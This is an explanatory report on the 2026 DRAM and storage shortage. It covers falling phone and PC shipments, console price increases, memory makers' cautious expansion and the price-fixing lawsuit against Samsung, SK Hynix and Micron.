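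Dropping the cheapest models makes sense when customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of the parts. It can also make sense when a cheap phone still makes a small profit, because the maker has a limited allocation of memory and earns more per gigabyte on expensive phones. By August 2026, some Android brands were giving up entry-level phones they could no longer sell profitably, according to IDC (2026).

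In May, TrendForce expected the average phone to have 10% more DRAM in 2026, although makers were fitting less in many models, according to I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). The drop in cheap phones, which have less memory, explains this forecast because it can raise the average even if no phone gets more.

Delaying a product makes sense mainly if its maker expects memory to become cheaper soon or can't risk committing to a price. Consoles are a good example, since the same model stays on sale for years. Tom's Hardware's *Brace for a barren landscape of new hardware launches* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Sony might postpone the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029. But a maker that delays has already paid for much of the development and earns nothing from it until the launch.

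The remaining choice is to accept less profit, which a company with a 3% margin can't do for long. This can be worthwhile if the increase in memory prices seems temporary, or if customers go on to buy other things. Services and accessories brought in over a third of the gross profit of HP's PC business, so a PC with a thin margin could still be worth selling. Apple usually keeps US iPhone prices steady between its September launches, and in 2025 it absorbed hundreds of millions of dollars in tariff costs, according to Reuters' *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* (2026).

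Most makers combined several of these responses. HP found cheaper suppliers, offered PCs with less memory and raised prices, all by February.

### Why large buyers suffered less

A large maker can afford to buy months' worth of memory in advance, and memory makers want to keep its business. It can also steer customers toward whichever models it has enough memory to build, and test chips from more suppliers. HP halved the time it needed to approve new components. A small company may have only one or two products, and if the memory for them doesn't arrive, it has nothing to sell. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in January that smaller PC makers were "missing the memory, they cannot complete the products", Reuters reports.

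Small makers also pay the new price sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that Framework, which makes repairable laptops, had to raise the prices of its computers and main circuit boards by 6–16% as its costs rose. According to TechRadar (2026), Pei of the phone maker Nothing said in January that brands had to either raise prices, by 30% or more in some cases, or downgrade their phones. By June, Pei said stocking up was no longer an option because memory makers decided how much each customer got.

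But size protected a company much less if it sold mainly cheap phones. Xiaomi and Transsion are among the world's eight largest phone brands, yet TrendForce considered them more vulnerable than Apple or Samsung because their customers would not accept large price increases. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) attributes Transsion's steep fall in sales that quarter to its reliance on phones under $200 and its purchases of DRAM on the open market. Apple is a very large buyer and also sells expensive devices, so its better results don't show how much size alone helped.

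## What happened to phones, computers, consoles, TVs and cars?

Companies shipped about a fifth fewer phones and PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a much steeper fall than analysts had forecast in January for the full year. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo raised the prices of consoles that were already on sale, and Apple raised the prices of some Macs and iPads by up to 25%.

On January 22, Reuters reported that IDC and Counterpoint expected phone sales to fall by at least 2% in 2026, although both had forecast growth a few months earlier. IDC expected PC shipments to fall by at least 4.9%, and TrendForce expected console sales to fall by 4.4%. Later forecasts were lower. In March, Omdia predicted a 7% fall in phone shipments, and by November it predicted a 12% fall, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* (2026). The research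 firm Gartner predicted a 10% fall in PC shipments, according to *Gartner* (Kobie, 2026).

| Product | January forecast for 2026 | Later forecasts for 2026 | July–September 2026 compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Down at least 2% (IDC, Counterpoint) | Down 7%, then 12% (Omdia) | Down 20% (Counterpoint, Omdia) or 22% (IDC) |
| PCs | Down at least 4.9% (IDC) | Down 10% (Gartner) | Down 20.1% (IDC) or 22.4% (Gartner) |
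| Consoles | Down 4.4% (TrendForce) | – | – |

The last column covers only one quarter, and phone shipments were much stronger at the start of the year. Omdia estimates that they grew 1% in the first quarter. In July it estimated that they fell 4% in the second quarter, and in October it raised that estimate to 6%. If all four quarters of 2025 had been the same size, shipments in the last quarter of 2026 would have to fall by 23–25% for the year to end 12% down. The required fall is actually a little smaller, because the holiday quarter is normally the largest. For the year to end only 2% down, last-quarter shipments would have to grow by about 16%.

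### Phones

In January, analysts expected makers of cheap and mid-range phones, such as Xiaomi, to suffer most, according to Reuters. Those companies did suffer most. The table shows Omdia's estimates for the third quarter, except for the last column and the "others" row, which are calculated from those estimates.

| Maker | Phones shipped (millions) | Change on a year earlier | Fewer phones (millions) |
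|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 | –5% | 3.0 |
| Apple | 56.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 | –29% | 12.5 |
| Oppo, with Realme and OnePlus | 23.4 | –39% | 15.0 |
| Vivo | 19.3 | –33% | 9.5 |
| Others | 67.0 | –26% | 23.7 |
| Total | 254.7 | –20% | 63.7 |

Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had sold about 35% of the world's phones a year earlier, but they accounted for 58% of the fall in shipments. Samsung and Apple increased their combined share from about 37% to 45%. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* (2026) also gives the 45% figure.

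Samsung did well partly because it still had cheap phones to sell. Omdia says Samsung's Galaxy A series, which covers low and middle price ranges, stayed competitive while rival Android brands were short of memory and raising prices.

Apple's result looks slightly better than it was. Shipments count phones sent to shops and distributors, and Omdia says some of those sellers stocked up on iPhones, expecting Apple to raise prices. In September, Apple launched two iPhone 18 Pro models and its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, but delayed the standard iPhone 18 until 2027. Omdia describes the delay as a way to sell the iPhone 17 for longer and steer demand for new models toward expensive ones, and does not attribute it to the memory shortage.

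Phone shipments fell most steeply in Africa, by 39%. According to Omdia, people there still wanted phones, but makers stopped chasing market share and shipped fewer to protect their margins. Shipments also fell by more than 20% in Latin America, the Middle East and Asia outside Greater China. Some customers kept their old phones or bought refurbished ones, and in some poorer countries people had to settle for feature phones, which can do little besides calls and texts.

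Besides the memory shortage, weaker currencies raised prices in many of these countries. If a currency falls 10% against the dollar, a phone maker has to raise its local price by about 11% to earn the same number of dollars. Inflation and living costs had also left people with less to spend. Shipments held up better in North America, partly because phone companies let customers pay in installments. A $100 price increase spread over three years adds less than $3 a month.

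Higher prices also made shops order less. A shop with $30,000 to spend on stock can buy 200 phones at $150 each, but only 150 at $200. Omdia says this made distributors and retailers cautious about restocking for the holidays, and that some independent shops might close.

IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, the largest fall it has recorded for any quarter. IDC says that memory costs had risen by about 350% from the previous year and that other important parts had also become expensive. Rojas's *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (2026) reports that Counterpoint also names memory as the main cause and estimates a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter total since 2012.

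IDC expected the situation to get worse, but also warned of a possible glut of phones. Some makers had raised their production plans, fearing that parts would be even scarcer in 2027. If demand stays weak, they may not be able to sell the extra phones. IDC therefore advised people who need a new phone to look for holiday offers rather than wait for prices to fall.

### Computers

Other PC makers besides HP also planned to charge more. In 2025, TrendForce reported that Dell and Lenovo were planning increases of up to 20% early in 2026, according to Reuters. Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, had already raised its prices in December, and its chief executive called the rise in memory costs "painful".

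Apple waited until June 25 to raise the prices of some MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%. It blamed memory and storage prices, saying it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly", according to Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026).

HP's revenue per PC was about 60% higher in the quarter to October than a year earlier. Higher memory and storage prices probably account for no more than two-thirds of that increase. They had raised the cost of a PC's parts by roughly 40%, but HP's percentage margins fell, so the added cost would have raised its PC prices by less than 40%. Much of the rest probably came from customers buying more expensive models. Revenue also includes services and accessories, which owners of older PCs keep buying, so revenue per PC rises when HP sells fewer PCs.

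Gartner saw the same change across the industry. Its analyst Namrata Banerjee said the cost of memory and storage was "now fully reflected in PC pricing" and that makers were using scarce parts in more expensive PCs.

Gartner put PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 55.4 million, down from 71.3 million a year earlier. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) gives a higher total of 62.7 million, but both firms' figures imply a fall of about 16 million. By Gartner's count, shipments had last been this low in early 2023, when makers and shops had too many unsold PCs. The main problems in 2026 were high prices and scarce parts.

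The third-quarter figure overstates the decline, because PC makers and shops had stocked up in the first half of the year to get ahead of price increases. IDC estimates that shipments fell only 3.8% in the second quarter. Over the two quarters together, they fell about 12%, which is probably closer to the underlying trend. PC shipments had also grown 8.1% in 2025, so the 2026 declines are measured against a strong year.

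Gartner's predicted 10% fall was for the whole year, although Kobie compares it with the third-quarter fall, which was twice as large. If shipments were flat in the first quarter and fell 3.8% in the second, a fall of about 14% in the last quarter would make Gartner's forecast correct. IDC's January forecast of a 4.9% fall for the year now looks much too optimistic. Given IDC's own figures for the second and third quarters, shipments would have to grow by about 4% in the last quarter to meet it.

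The three largest PC makers shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026). That is nearly three-quarters of the industry's total fall, and more than their usual share of the market. They had better access to memory than small companies, but they may have shipped more PCs early, which would have left them with fewer to ship in the summer.

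Apple gained 1.7 percentage points of PC market share, according to Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026* (2026), even though its price increases were already in force. Because the whole market shrank by 22.4%, Apple could still have sold fewer Macs than a year earlier. If its share had risen from 10% to 11.7%, for example, its shipments would have fallen by about 9%.

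By October, shops were worried about having too many PCs, which suggests that high prices were holding back sales more than a lack of parts was. IDC thought this might lead to some discounts, but expected prices to stay well above their level a year earlier. It also cited disrupted logistics and a weaker economy, so the memory shortage doesn't explain the whole fall in shipments.

### Consoles

Console makers have little room to absorb higher costs, because they often sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games. They also can't reduce the memory in a console, because they sell the same model for years and existing games need the full amount.

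| Console | Old US price | New US price | Increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% | April 2 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% | April 2 |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% | August 1 |
| Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $449.99 | $599.99 | 33% | August 1 |
| Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | September 1 |

Sony blamed "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" in its announcement, PlayStation (2026), and did not mention memory. But in June, PlayStation head Hideaki Nishino said that Sony could not absorb all the increases in component costs, according to GamingBolt's *PlayStation President Says Sony Can’t “Absorb All Component Cost Increases”* (2026). US tariffs are unlikely to be the main reason, because Sony raised its prices worldwide.

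Memory may not explain all of the price increases. Game Informer (2026) reports that the PlayStation Portal rose from $199.99 to $249.99, or 25%, a larger percentage increase than for any PlayStation 5 model. The Portal is a handheld that streams games, so it should need much less memory than a console. Sony had also raised PlayStation 5 prices in Europe and some other places in April 2025, and in the United States that August, before the steep rise in DRAM prices.

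### How much of the Xbox increase came from memory?

Microsoft announced that Xbox consoles with 512 gigabytes of storage would cost $100 more and those with 1 terabyte $150 more, because the price of console memory and storage had risen to more than 2.5 times its earlier level (Xbox, 2026). The company also dropped the 2-terabyte model, offered interest-free installments and planned to sell more used consoles.

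Memory and storage costs could account for the whole August increase. If these costs rose to exactly 2.5 times their earlier level and Microsoft added only the extra cost, they would have risen from about $100 to $250 for a 1-terabyte console. The $100 figure is plausible because a terabyte of flash alone cost about $38 in July 2025, at the chip prices reported by Phison's chief executive. Microsoft also raised the surcharge for an extra 512 gigabytes in the Series S by $50, which again points to storage costs.

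Microsoft expected prices to double again by the fall of 2027. On the same assumptions, that would add another $250 to the cost of each 1-terabyte console, far more than the first increase.

Earlier increases had other causes. Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150* (2026) reports that the Series X with a disc drive now costs $300 more than at its launch in 2020. Half of that comes from the August increase, and the rest from earlier ones, including two in 2025. The second 2025 increase took effect on October 3, and TweakTown's *Xbox price increased in US for second time this year* (2025) links it to tariffs as well as component costs. DRAM contract prices had hardly begun to climb by then, so the shortage can't explain much of that increase.

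### Why did the Switch 2 rise most in Japan?

In February, investors asked Nintendo whether expensive memory might force it to change the price of the Switch 2. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, declined to give details of individual components, according to Nintendo's *Q&A Summary* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) reports that US tariffs had already cut the company's profit margins.

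Nintendo announced the Switch 2 price increases in the spring. The price rose by 20% in Japan, from 49,980 to 59,980 yen, compared with 11% in the United States, 8% in Canada and 6% in Europe, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Hike Confirmed* (2026). US tariffs can't have caused Japan's larger increase, since Japanese buyers don't pay them.

The exchange rate is a more likely explanation. At the August 2026 rate of about 158 yen to the dollar, the old Japanese price was worth $316. The new one is worth about $380, still $120 less than the US price. Bloomberg reports that Nintendo had set a low price in Japan to attract customers.

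In Japan, Nintendo gave soaring memory prices as its reason for raising the Switch 2's price by 10,000 yen, according to *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* (2026). But Nintendo's president, Furukawa, told investors that no single factor was responsible and also cited exchange rates and the price of oil. Nintendo expected components and tariffs together to cost it about 100 billion yen in the year to March 2027, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M* (2026).

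Nintendo expected to sell 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles that year, so 100 billion yen comes to about 6,100 yen ($38) per console. That is less than the price increase in either Japan or the United States, even though that figure includes tariffs. So memory probably accounts for only part of the increase, at least in the first year. But Furukawa expected component prices to keep rising and said the new price passed on only some of the costs, so memory's share could grow.

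Expected sales are 16.9% lower than in the previous year, but that year included the console's launch, when sales were far above Nintendo's expectations, so the drop isn't good evidence that the higher price was driving customers away. Furukawa did say that the price increase would make some people less likely to buy the console. Nintendo's profit for April to June rose 53.5%, helped by a Super Mario film, even though its sales fell 9.5% (Fortune, 2026).

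### Valve's Steam Machine

The Steam Machine is a small gaming PC from Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Valve announced it in November 2025 and planned to release it in early 2026. It then postponed the Steam Machine and its Steam Frame headset to the first half of the year because memory and storage were scarce and getting more expensive, according to Thurrott's *Valve Delays Steam Machine and Steam Frame* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Valve changes Steam Machine release date to this 'year'* (2026) reports that Valve later promised only to release the Steam Machine "this year".

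Valve finally announced prices for the Steam Machine in June. The version with 512 gigabytes of storage costs $1,049 without a controller, and the 2-terabyte version costs $1,349. *Steam Machine Launches Above $ 1000* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Valve had designed the machine expecting parts to become cheaper and easier to get. Valve could get enough parts for only a limited number of machines, so it planned to take reservations and choose buyers at random.

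Valve's engineers said the $1,049 Steam Machine model could have cost around $300 less without the shortage (Koselke, 2026, *Valve's $1,049 Steam Machine could've cost around $300 less*). That would mean the shortage raised its price by about 40%. This is one of the few manufacturer estimates that separate the shortage's effect from everything else in the price. However, nobody outside Valve can check it, and the company has an interest in blaming the shortage for a price that many customers found too high.

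### TVs, routers and cars

Many televisions, routers and cars use DDR3 or DDR4, older types of memory that had also become scarce, and their makers can't quickly switch to newer types. The effect on a product's price depends on how much of its cost is memory. In October 2026, a 1-gigabyte DDR4 chip cost $27.50 under contract. One such chip would cost about a third of the price of an $80 router, while 16 would cost $440, or about 1% of the price of a $40,000 car. Carmakers can afford the chips more easily than router makers can, but they can't finish a car if an essential chip is missing.

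In the spring of 2026, groups representing US carmakers, broadband companies, medical device makers and retailers wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about the shortage. They warned that it was raising the cost of building and maintaining internet networks and affecting the production and availability of cars and medical devices, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Memory Chip Shortage Drives Up Electronics Prices* (2026). The article names no factory that had stopped production. The groups wanted the government to act and had a reason to stress the danger, so their letter is better evidence of rising costs and worry about supply than of stoppages.

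### Did the shortage raise inflation?

The clearest sign of the shortage in US consumer price statistics is in a small category, computer software and accessories. Its prices were 14.5% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, a record increase, according to Axios. They had almost always fallen during the previous 25 years. The category includes flash drives and other storage devices, but also software, which contains no memory chips. If software made up half of the category and its price had not changed, the prices of the other products would have risen by 29%.

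The May figure came before Apple raised prices in June and before the US price increases for the Xbox and Switch 2, so later figures for computers and consoles should show more of the effect.

Even large increases in device prices have a limited effect on overall inflation, because people spend much more on housing, food and transport. If phones, computers and consoles made up 1% of household spending and their prices rose by 20%, consumer prices as a whole would rise by 0.2%. The effect on the annual inflation rate would disappear after a year unless device prices kept rising.

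Some of the increase doesn't appear on the price tag. A phone that still costs $300 but has less memory is worse value than the model it replaced. Statisticians try to adjust for such changes in quality, so official figures can show a price increase even when the sticker price hasn't changed. The figures can't fully measure the loss to someone who wants a $100 phone when nobody is selling one.

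## Why did memory and storage makers not expand faster?

A new memory factory takes several years to build, so one started in late 2025 could not have helped buyers in January 2026. To have a factory ready by then, makers would have had to start building in the early 2020s, shortly before or during a slump in which they lost billions of dollars. But the makers also chose to be cautious. Seagate said it would not make more hard drives, and DRAM makers promised investors "discipline" while their customers were short of chips. Buyers in the United States have accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of agreeing with each other to restrict supply.

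### How long does a new factory take?

Micron's projects in Idaho and New York show roughly how long each stage of expansion takes. Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing executive, described the Idaho timetable in early 2026, as reported in TweakTown's *Micron VP says memory shortages will NOT improve before 2028*.

| Stage | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Finding a large site with enough power and water, and getting approval to build | New York: over three years, from the announcement in October 2022 to January 2026 |
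| Building and cleanroom | Putting up the factory, then fitting the air filters, pipes and wiring | Idaho: about four and a half years, from groundbreaking to the first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tools and qualification | Installing the machines, raising the share of working chips and getting customers' approval | Idaho: at least another six months, with meaningful output in 2028 |

Qualification is slow because a wafer spends months passing through the factory. If engineers find a fault in the finished chips and change a production step, they wait months to see whether the change worked. Customers then test the chips in their own products before they accept large deliveries. Moore said AI customers are especially demanding.

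Makers can bring new production forward somewhat. In December 2025, Micron moved its target for the first Idaho wafers from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year, and it was also ordering equipment earlier. But it said cleanrooms were taking longer to build in many parts of the world. A likely reason is that several chipmakers want the same specialist builders at once.

At the pace of Micron's first Idaho factory, construction of a new factory would have had to start by early 2021 for it to supply large quantities of chips in January 2026. Micron hopes to build its second Idaho factory faster, starting in 2026 and opening by the end of 2028. Even at that speed, construction would have had to start around early 2023, when memory makers were losing money on much of what they sold.

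Buying an existing factory avoids most of the construction. In January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to buy the P5 site in Taiwan from Powerchip (PSMC) (Sen, 2026, *Micron CEO Calls Memory 'Key Enabler' Of AI*). Micron would still have to install its own DRAM equipment and qualify the chips. The purchase would change who uses the cleanroom and what they make there, but it would not add to the world's total cleanroom space.

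### What can makers add within a year?

Most of the extra DRAM in 2026 had to come from existing factories. Micron planned to ship about 20% more bits that year, mainly by moving production to its 1-gamma process, which fits 30% more bits than 1-beta into the same area. It expected 1-gamma to provide most of its bits in the second half of the year.

Suppose a maker produces all its wafers on 1-beta and wants to get half of its bits from 1-gamma. It has to convert about 43% of its wafers, which raises its total bit output by 13%. The real gain is smaller, because the conversion interrupts production and the new process may need more steps. If the converted lines process 8% fewer wafers, total bit output rises by only about 8%. To reach 20%, a maker would therefore need to replace some older processes, which brings a larger gain, or put more machines into its remaining cleanroom space.

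Some makers did have space left. SK Hynix was filling its new M15X factory in Cheongju sooner than planned, according to Futurum Group's *SK Hynix Q4 FY 2025*. Samsung told investors on January 29 that it would spend more to use new factories and cleanroom space, Digital Today reports. This suggests that a lack of equipment, and not only a lack of buildings, limited Samsung's output. If so, it could probably have made more DRAM in early 2026 by ordering machines a year earlier. But hardly anyone then was predicting a shortage on this scale, and even in January 2026 the forecasts for the next three months were much too low.

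### The slump of 2022–23

During the pandemic, people bought a lot of computers and phones. When those sales fell in 2022, device makers had too much memory in their warehouses and stopped ordering, and prices collapsed. Micron reported a net loss of about $5.8 billion for the financial year that ended in August 2023. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won (about $11 billion).

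SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022. Samsung held out for about four and a half months before announcing its own on April 7, 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

The cuts had lasting effects. Micron expected its wafer capacity in 2024 still to be more than 10% below its 2022 peak, so it would need an increase of at least 11% to return to that peak. The makers also had less cash for new buildings in 2023, about the last year they could start one and open it by early 2026.

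Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 16.4 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025 alone, Digital Today reports, more than it had lost in all of 2023. Within three years, its managers had therefore seen how expensive it can be to have either too much factory capacity or too little.

### What did the makers tell investors?

On its call of December 17, 2025, Micron told investors that industry supply would remain "substantially short" of demand for the foreseeable future. It raised its planned capital spending (on buildings and equipment) for the financial year by 11%, from $18 billion to $20 billion, and promised to remain "disciplined with our capex plans". Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by almost half in the same quarter.

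Micron was not short of money. From September to November, its operations brought in $8.4 billion in cash. It invested $4.5 billion of this, reduced its debt by $2.7 billion and spent $300 million buying back its own shares. To invest $20 billion over the year, it needed to average about $5.2 billion in each of the remaining three quarters, not much more than it was already spending. Slow construction may explain some of this restraint, since a company can't install machines until the building is ready for them.

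SK Hynix expected its capital spending to rise significantly in 2026, but told investors in January that it would keep to "capex discipline". Digital Today explains this as weighing how clearly the company can foresee demand. Futurum Group's *Samsung Electronics Q4 FY 2025 Highlights AI-Driven Memory Strength* quotes Samsung's finance chief, Soon Cheol Park, on "a meaningful increase in our CapEx". He said the money would go mainly toward adopting Samsung's newest DRAM and flash processes faster.

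Flash makers were at least as careful. In early January, TrendForce forecast that all types of flash would become more expensive, partly because of the makers' "disciplined capacity management." It also said that suppliers of enterprise SSDs were putting profits first and controlling their shipments. TrendForce's account is better evidence of restraint than the makers' own promises of discipline, which are partly meant to please shareholders.

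Seagate was the most explicit about not raising production. On its January 27 call, chief executive Dave Mosley promised to maintain "supply discipline" and to meet growing demand "without increasing unit production volume", according to the transcript. In the previous quarter, the company had spent $116 million, about 4% of its revenue, on buildings and equipment, and more than five times as much on retiring debt and paying dividends. Micron's capital spending was about 33% of revenue, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because hard drive factories need much less expensive equipment.

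Seagate's average nearline drive held 22% more than a year earlier, which reduced the harm its decision did to buyers. Mosley also thought prices might be "flat to slightly up" in the next couple of years, while DRAM prices were doubling. But data centers were waiting up to two years for additional drives, and a company that wanted to fill those orders quickly would have tried to make more drives as well as larger ones.

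### When is it better to wait?

A maker that orders a factory in 2026 doesn't know what memory will sell for when the factory opens. Suppose the factory costs $20 billion and opens in 2028. If prices are still high then, its lifetime earnings are worth $35 billion in today's money. If prices have slumped by then, they are worth only $10 billion.

The maker could instead wait until 2027, when it will know which way prices are going, and build only if they stay high. (In reality it would still be unsure.) The factory would then open in 2029 and miss a very profitable year, so its earnings would be worth $27 billion. After subtracting the cost of the factory, the gains and losses are:

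| | Prices stay high | Prices slump |
|---|---|---|
| Order in 2026 | $15 billion gain | $10 billion loss |
| Wait until 2027 | $7 billion gain | Nothing, because the maker doesn't build |

If *p* is the chance of a slump, the average results in billions of dollars are:

Order in 2026: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

Wait until 2027: 7(1 − p) = 7 − 7p

Ordering in 2026 is better than waiting only if *p*, the chance of a slump, is below 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. A factory ordered in 2026 would still make money on average until that chance reached 60%, so between 44% and 60% a sensible company turns down a profitable factory because it expects to make more by waiting. At 50%, for instance, ordering in 2026 brings an average gain of $2.5 billion, and waiting brings $3.5 billion.

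These numbers are invented, and a maker that expected a longer boom would give more weight to the profits it would miss. But they show why makers wanted long-term agreements before building. Customers could promise to buy enough memory at a fixed price to halve the loss in a slump to $5 billion. Ordering in 2026 would then be better if the chance of a slump was below about 62%.

The chance of a slump also depends on what the other makers do. Prices may hardly change if only Micron builds a factory, but if all three large makers build at the same time, the extra supply could cause the slump they fear. Each maker therefore has a reason to follow the others' investor calls for signs of plans to expand.

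### The projects and the money

Only a few of the large projects under way in January 2026 could increase supply within two years. The table lists the plans Micron and SK Hynix had announced by the end of that month.

| Project | State in January 2026 | First output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju | New factory, filling up ahead of schedule | Growing during 2026 |
| Micron, first Idaho factory | Under construction | Mid-2027, with meaningful output in 2028 |
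| Micron, HBM packaging in Singapore | On schedule | 2027 |
| Micron, second Idaho factory | Construction due to start in 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
| Micron, first New York factory | Broke ground on January 16 | 2030 or later |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin factory | Under construction | Described only as medium to long term |

Micron's $100 billion for New York covers the whole site, not just the first factory. Sen reports that Micron planned to invest a total of about $200 billion in US manufacturing and research. The company was also adding cleanroom space in Hiroshima, Japan, for newer DRAM processes.

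Some of these projects do not increase DRAM wafer production. The Singapore plant stacks and packages HBM, and SK Hynix was preparing two packaging plants, in Cheongju and Indiana. Packaging plants let makers turn more of their DRAM into HBM, but do not by themselves increase the supply of ordinary memory for laptops. They even reduce that supply if they encourage makers to switch more wafers to HBM.

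Spending plans grew quickly after January. Before December, Micron had expected to invest $18 billion in the financial year ending in August 2026. In March, it raised that figure to more than $25 billion, an increase of at least 39%, and said spending the following year would be more than $10 billion higher, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). The plan for 2027 was therefore close to double the original $18 billion.

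This increase is some evidence that money had partly limited Micron's expansion. If construction had been the only limit in December, Micron could hardly have spent another $5 billion within the same financial year. But some of the extra money may have gone to higher prices for the same work or to deposits on machines that would arrive later, neither of which would have added much memory in 2026.

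Investors did not necessarily welcome the spending. Analysts had expected Micron to invest $22.4 billion that year, but the company planned to spend more, and Bloomberg Law reported that this overshadowed an otherwise upbeat forecast. Shareholders who remember the last slump can make a chief executive hesitate to order a factory, even when customers are desperate for chips.

Samsung's total is harder to interpret because its chip division also makes processors. According to Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026), the division invested 47.5 trillion won, or about $33 billion, in 2025. The spending went toward newer processes and upgrades of current lines, according to the statement, which gives no figure for memory. In late May 2026, S&P Global (2026) still described Samsung's planned increase for the year only as significant.

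### Did the makers benefit from their own caution?

The three companies that sell about 90% of the world's DRAM certainly benefited from scarcity, and they don't need a secret agreement to do so. The factory example above omits an important cost to an established maker, because a new factory reduces the value of the maker's other memory.

Suppose the new factory lowers memory prices by 4% in 2028 if they are still high, and its owner sells $75 billion of other memory that year. The owner then loses $3 billion on those sales, so the gain from ordering in 2026 shrinks from $15 billion to $12 billion. From 2029 on, the effect on prices is the same whether the owner ordered early or waited. Waiting is then better if the chance of a slump is above 33%, instead of 44%. For a newcomer with no other memory to sell, the threshold stays at 44%. For the largest makers, $75 billion is a low estimate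 at 2026 prices, because Samsung sold about that much DRAM in the third quarter alone.

Economists call this market power, and it is legal as long as each company decides independently. It is hard to distinguish from prudence, because both lead a company to wait longer before it builds. On an investor call, an executive who fears another downturn like the one in 2023 would say much the same as one who wants to keep prices high.

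Market power can't explain why no new factories opened in early 2026, since that depended mostly on decisions made from 2021 to 2023, when AI companies' orders for memory were still small. It could help explain why makers didn't order more machines for existing buildings in 2025, and why flash makers kept cutting output into the second half of that year. In October 2026, Han wrote that DRAM makers were still restricting shipments. But a maker may restrict deliveries to one customer because it has promised the chips to another, and in January TrendForce found that DRAM makers had almost no stock to hold back.

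### The antitrust suit

On June 25, 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They want to represent other people who bought the companies' DRAM indirectly, for example inside a computer. The plaintiffs allege that the companies jointly cut production, moved to HBM and abandoned older chips, and that they kept reducing the supply of conventional DRAM "contrary to all economic and business logic" (quoted in MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026).

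LitNews reports that, according to the plaintiffs, prices rose 697% in 18 months, to about eight times their earlier level. Average contract prices rose less than that, so the figure may describe particular products or the spot market. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) cites a Korean report that gives a similar increase, but over four years.

US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, but it allows them to watch each other and make similar choices, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement, such as an email or a witness, must therefore point to additional facts that would be hard to explain without an agreement.

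DRAM makers have broken this law before. In the 2000s, Samsung and SK Hynix pleaded guilty to price fixing in a US investigation that led to prison sentences for executives and $731 million in fines, according to TweakTown's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron are being sued*. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices* reports that a class action from that time ended in a $345 million settlement in 2006.

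A later suit accused the same three companies of restricting supply from 2016 to 2018, but a district court dismissed it in 2020 and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, writes that federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts, and that the new case relies on the move to HBM to get a different result.

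In September 2026 the companies asked the court to dismiss the new suit too. They called it a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. They argued that booming demand for AI explained their behavior, and that they had cut production at different times and left the DDR4 market on different schedules.

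Judge Noël Wise refused on November 14, though she agreed with the companies on several points. The table is based on the account in LitNews.

| Allegation | The judge's view |
|---|---|
| All three cut output in 2022–23 | Close enough in time to count as parallel conduct |
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the move began |
| They tied up supply in long-term HBM contracts, Micron closed Crucial, and none expanded despite record prices | Suggests an agreement |
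| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories | Suggests an agreement, because such decisions are hard to reverse |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4 | Suggests an agreement, because the companies gave no reason that she could consider |
| All three stopped making DDR3 | Rejected, because Micron had continued to make it |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | "Strongly" supports the claim of a conspiracy |
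| Statements to investors and meetings at trade conferences | Did not help the plaintiffs |

The judge has not found that the companies conspired, because at this stage a US court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* also stresses that the ruling doesn't mean the companies are guilty.

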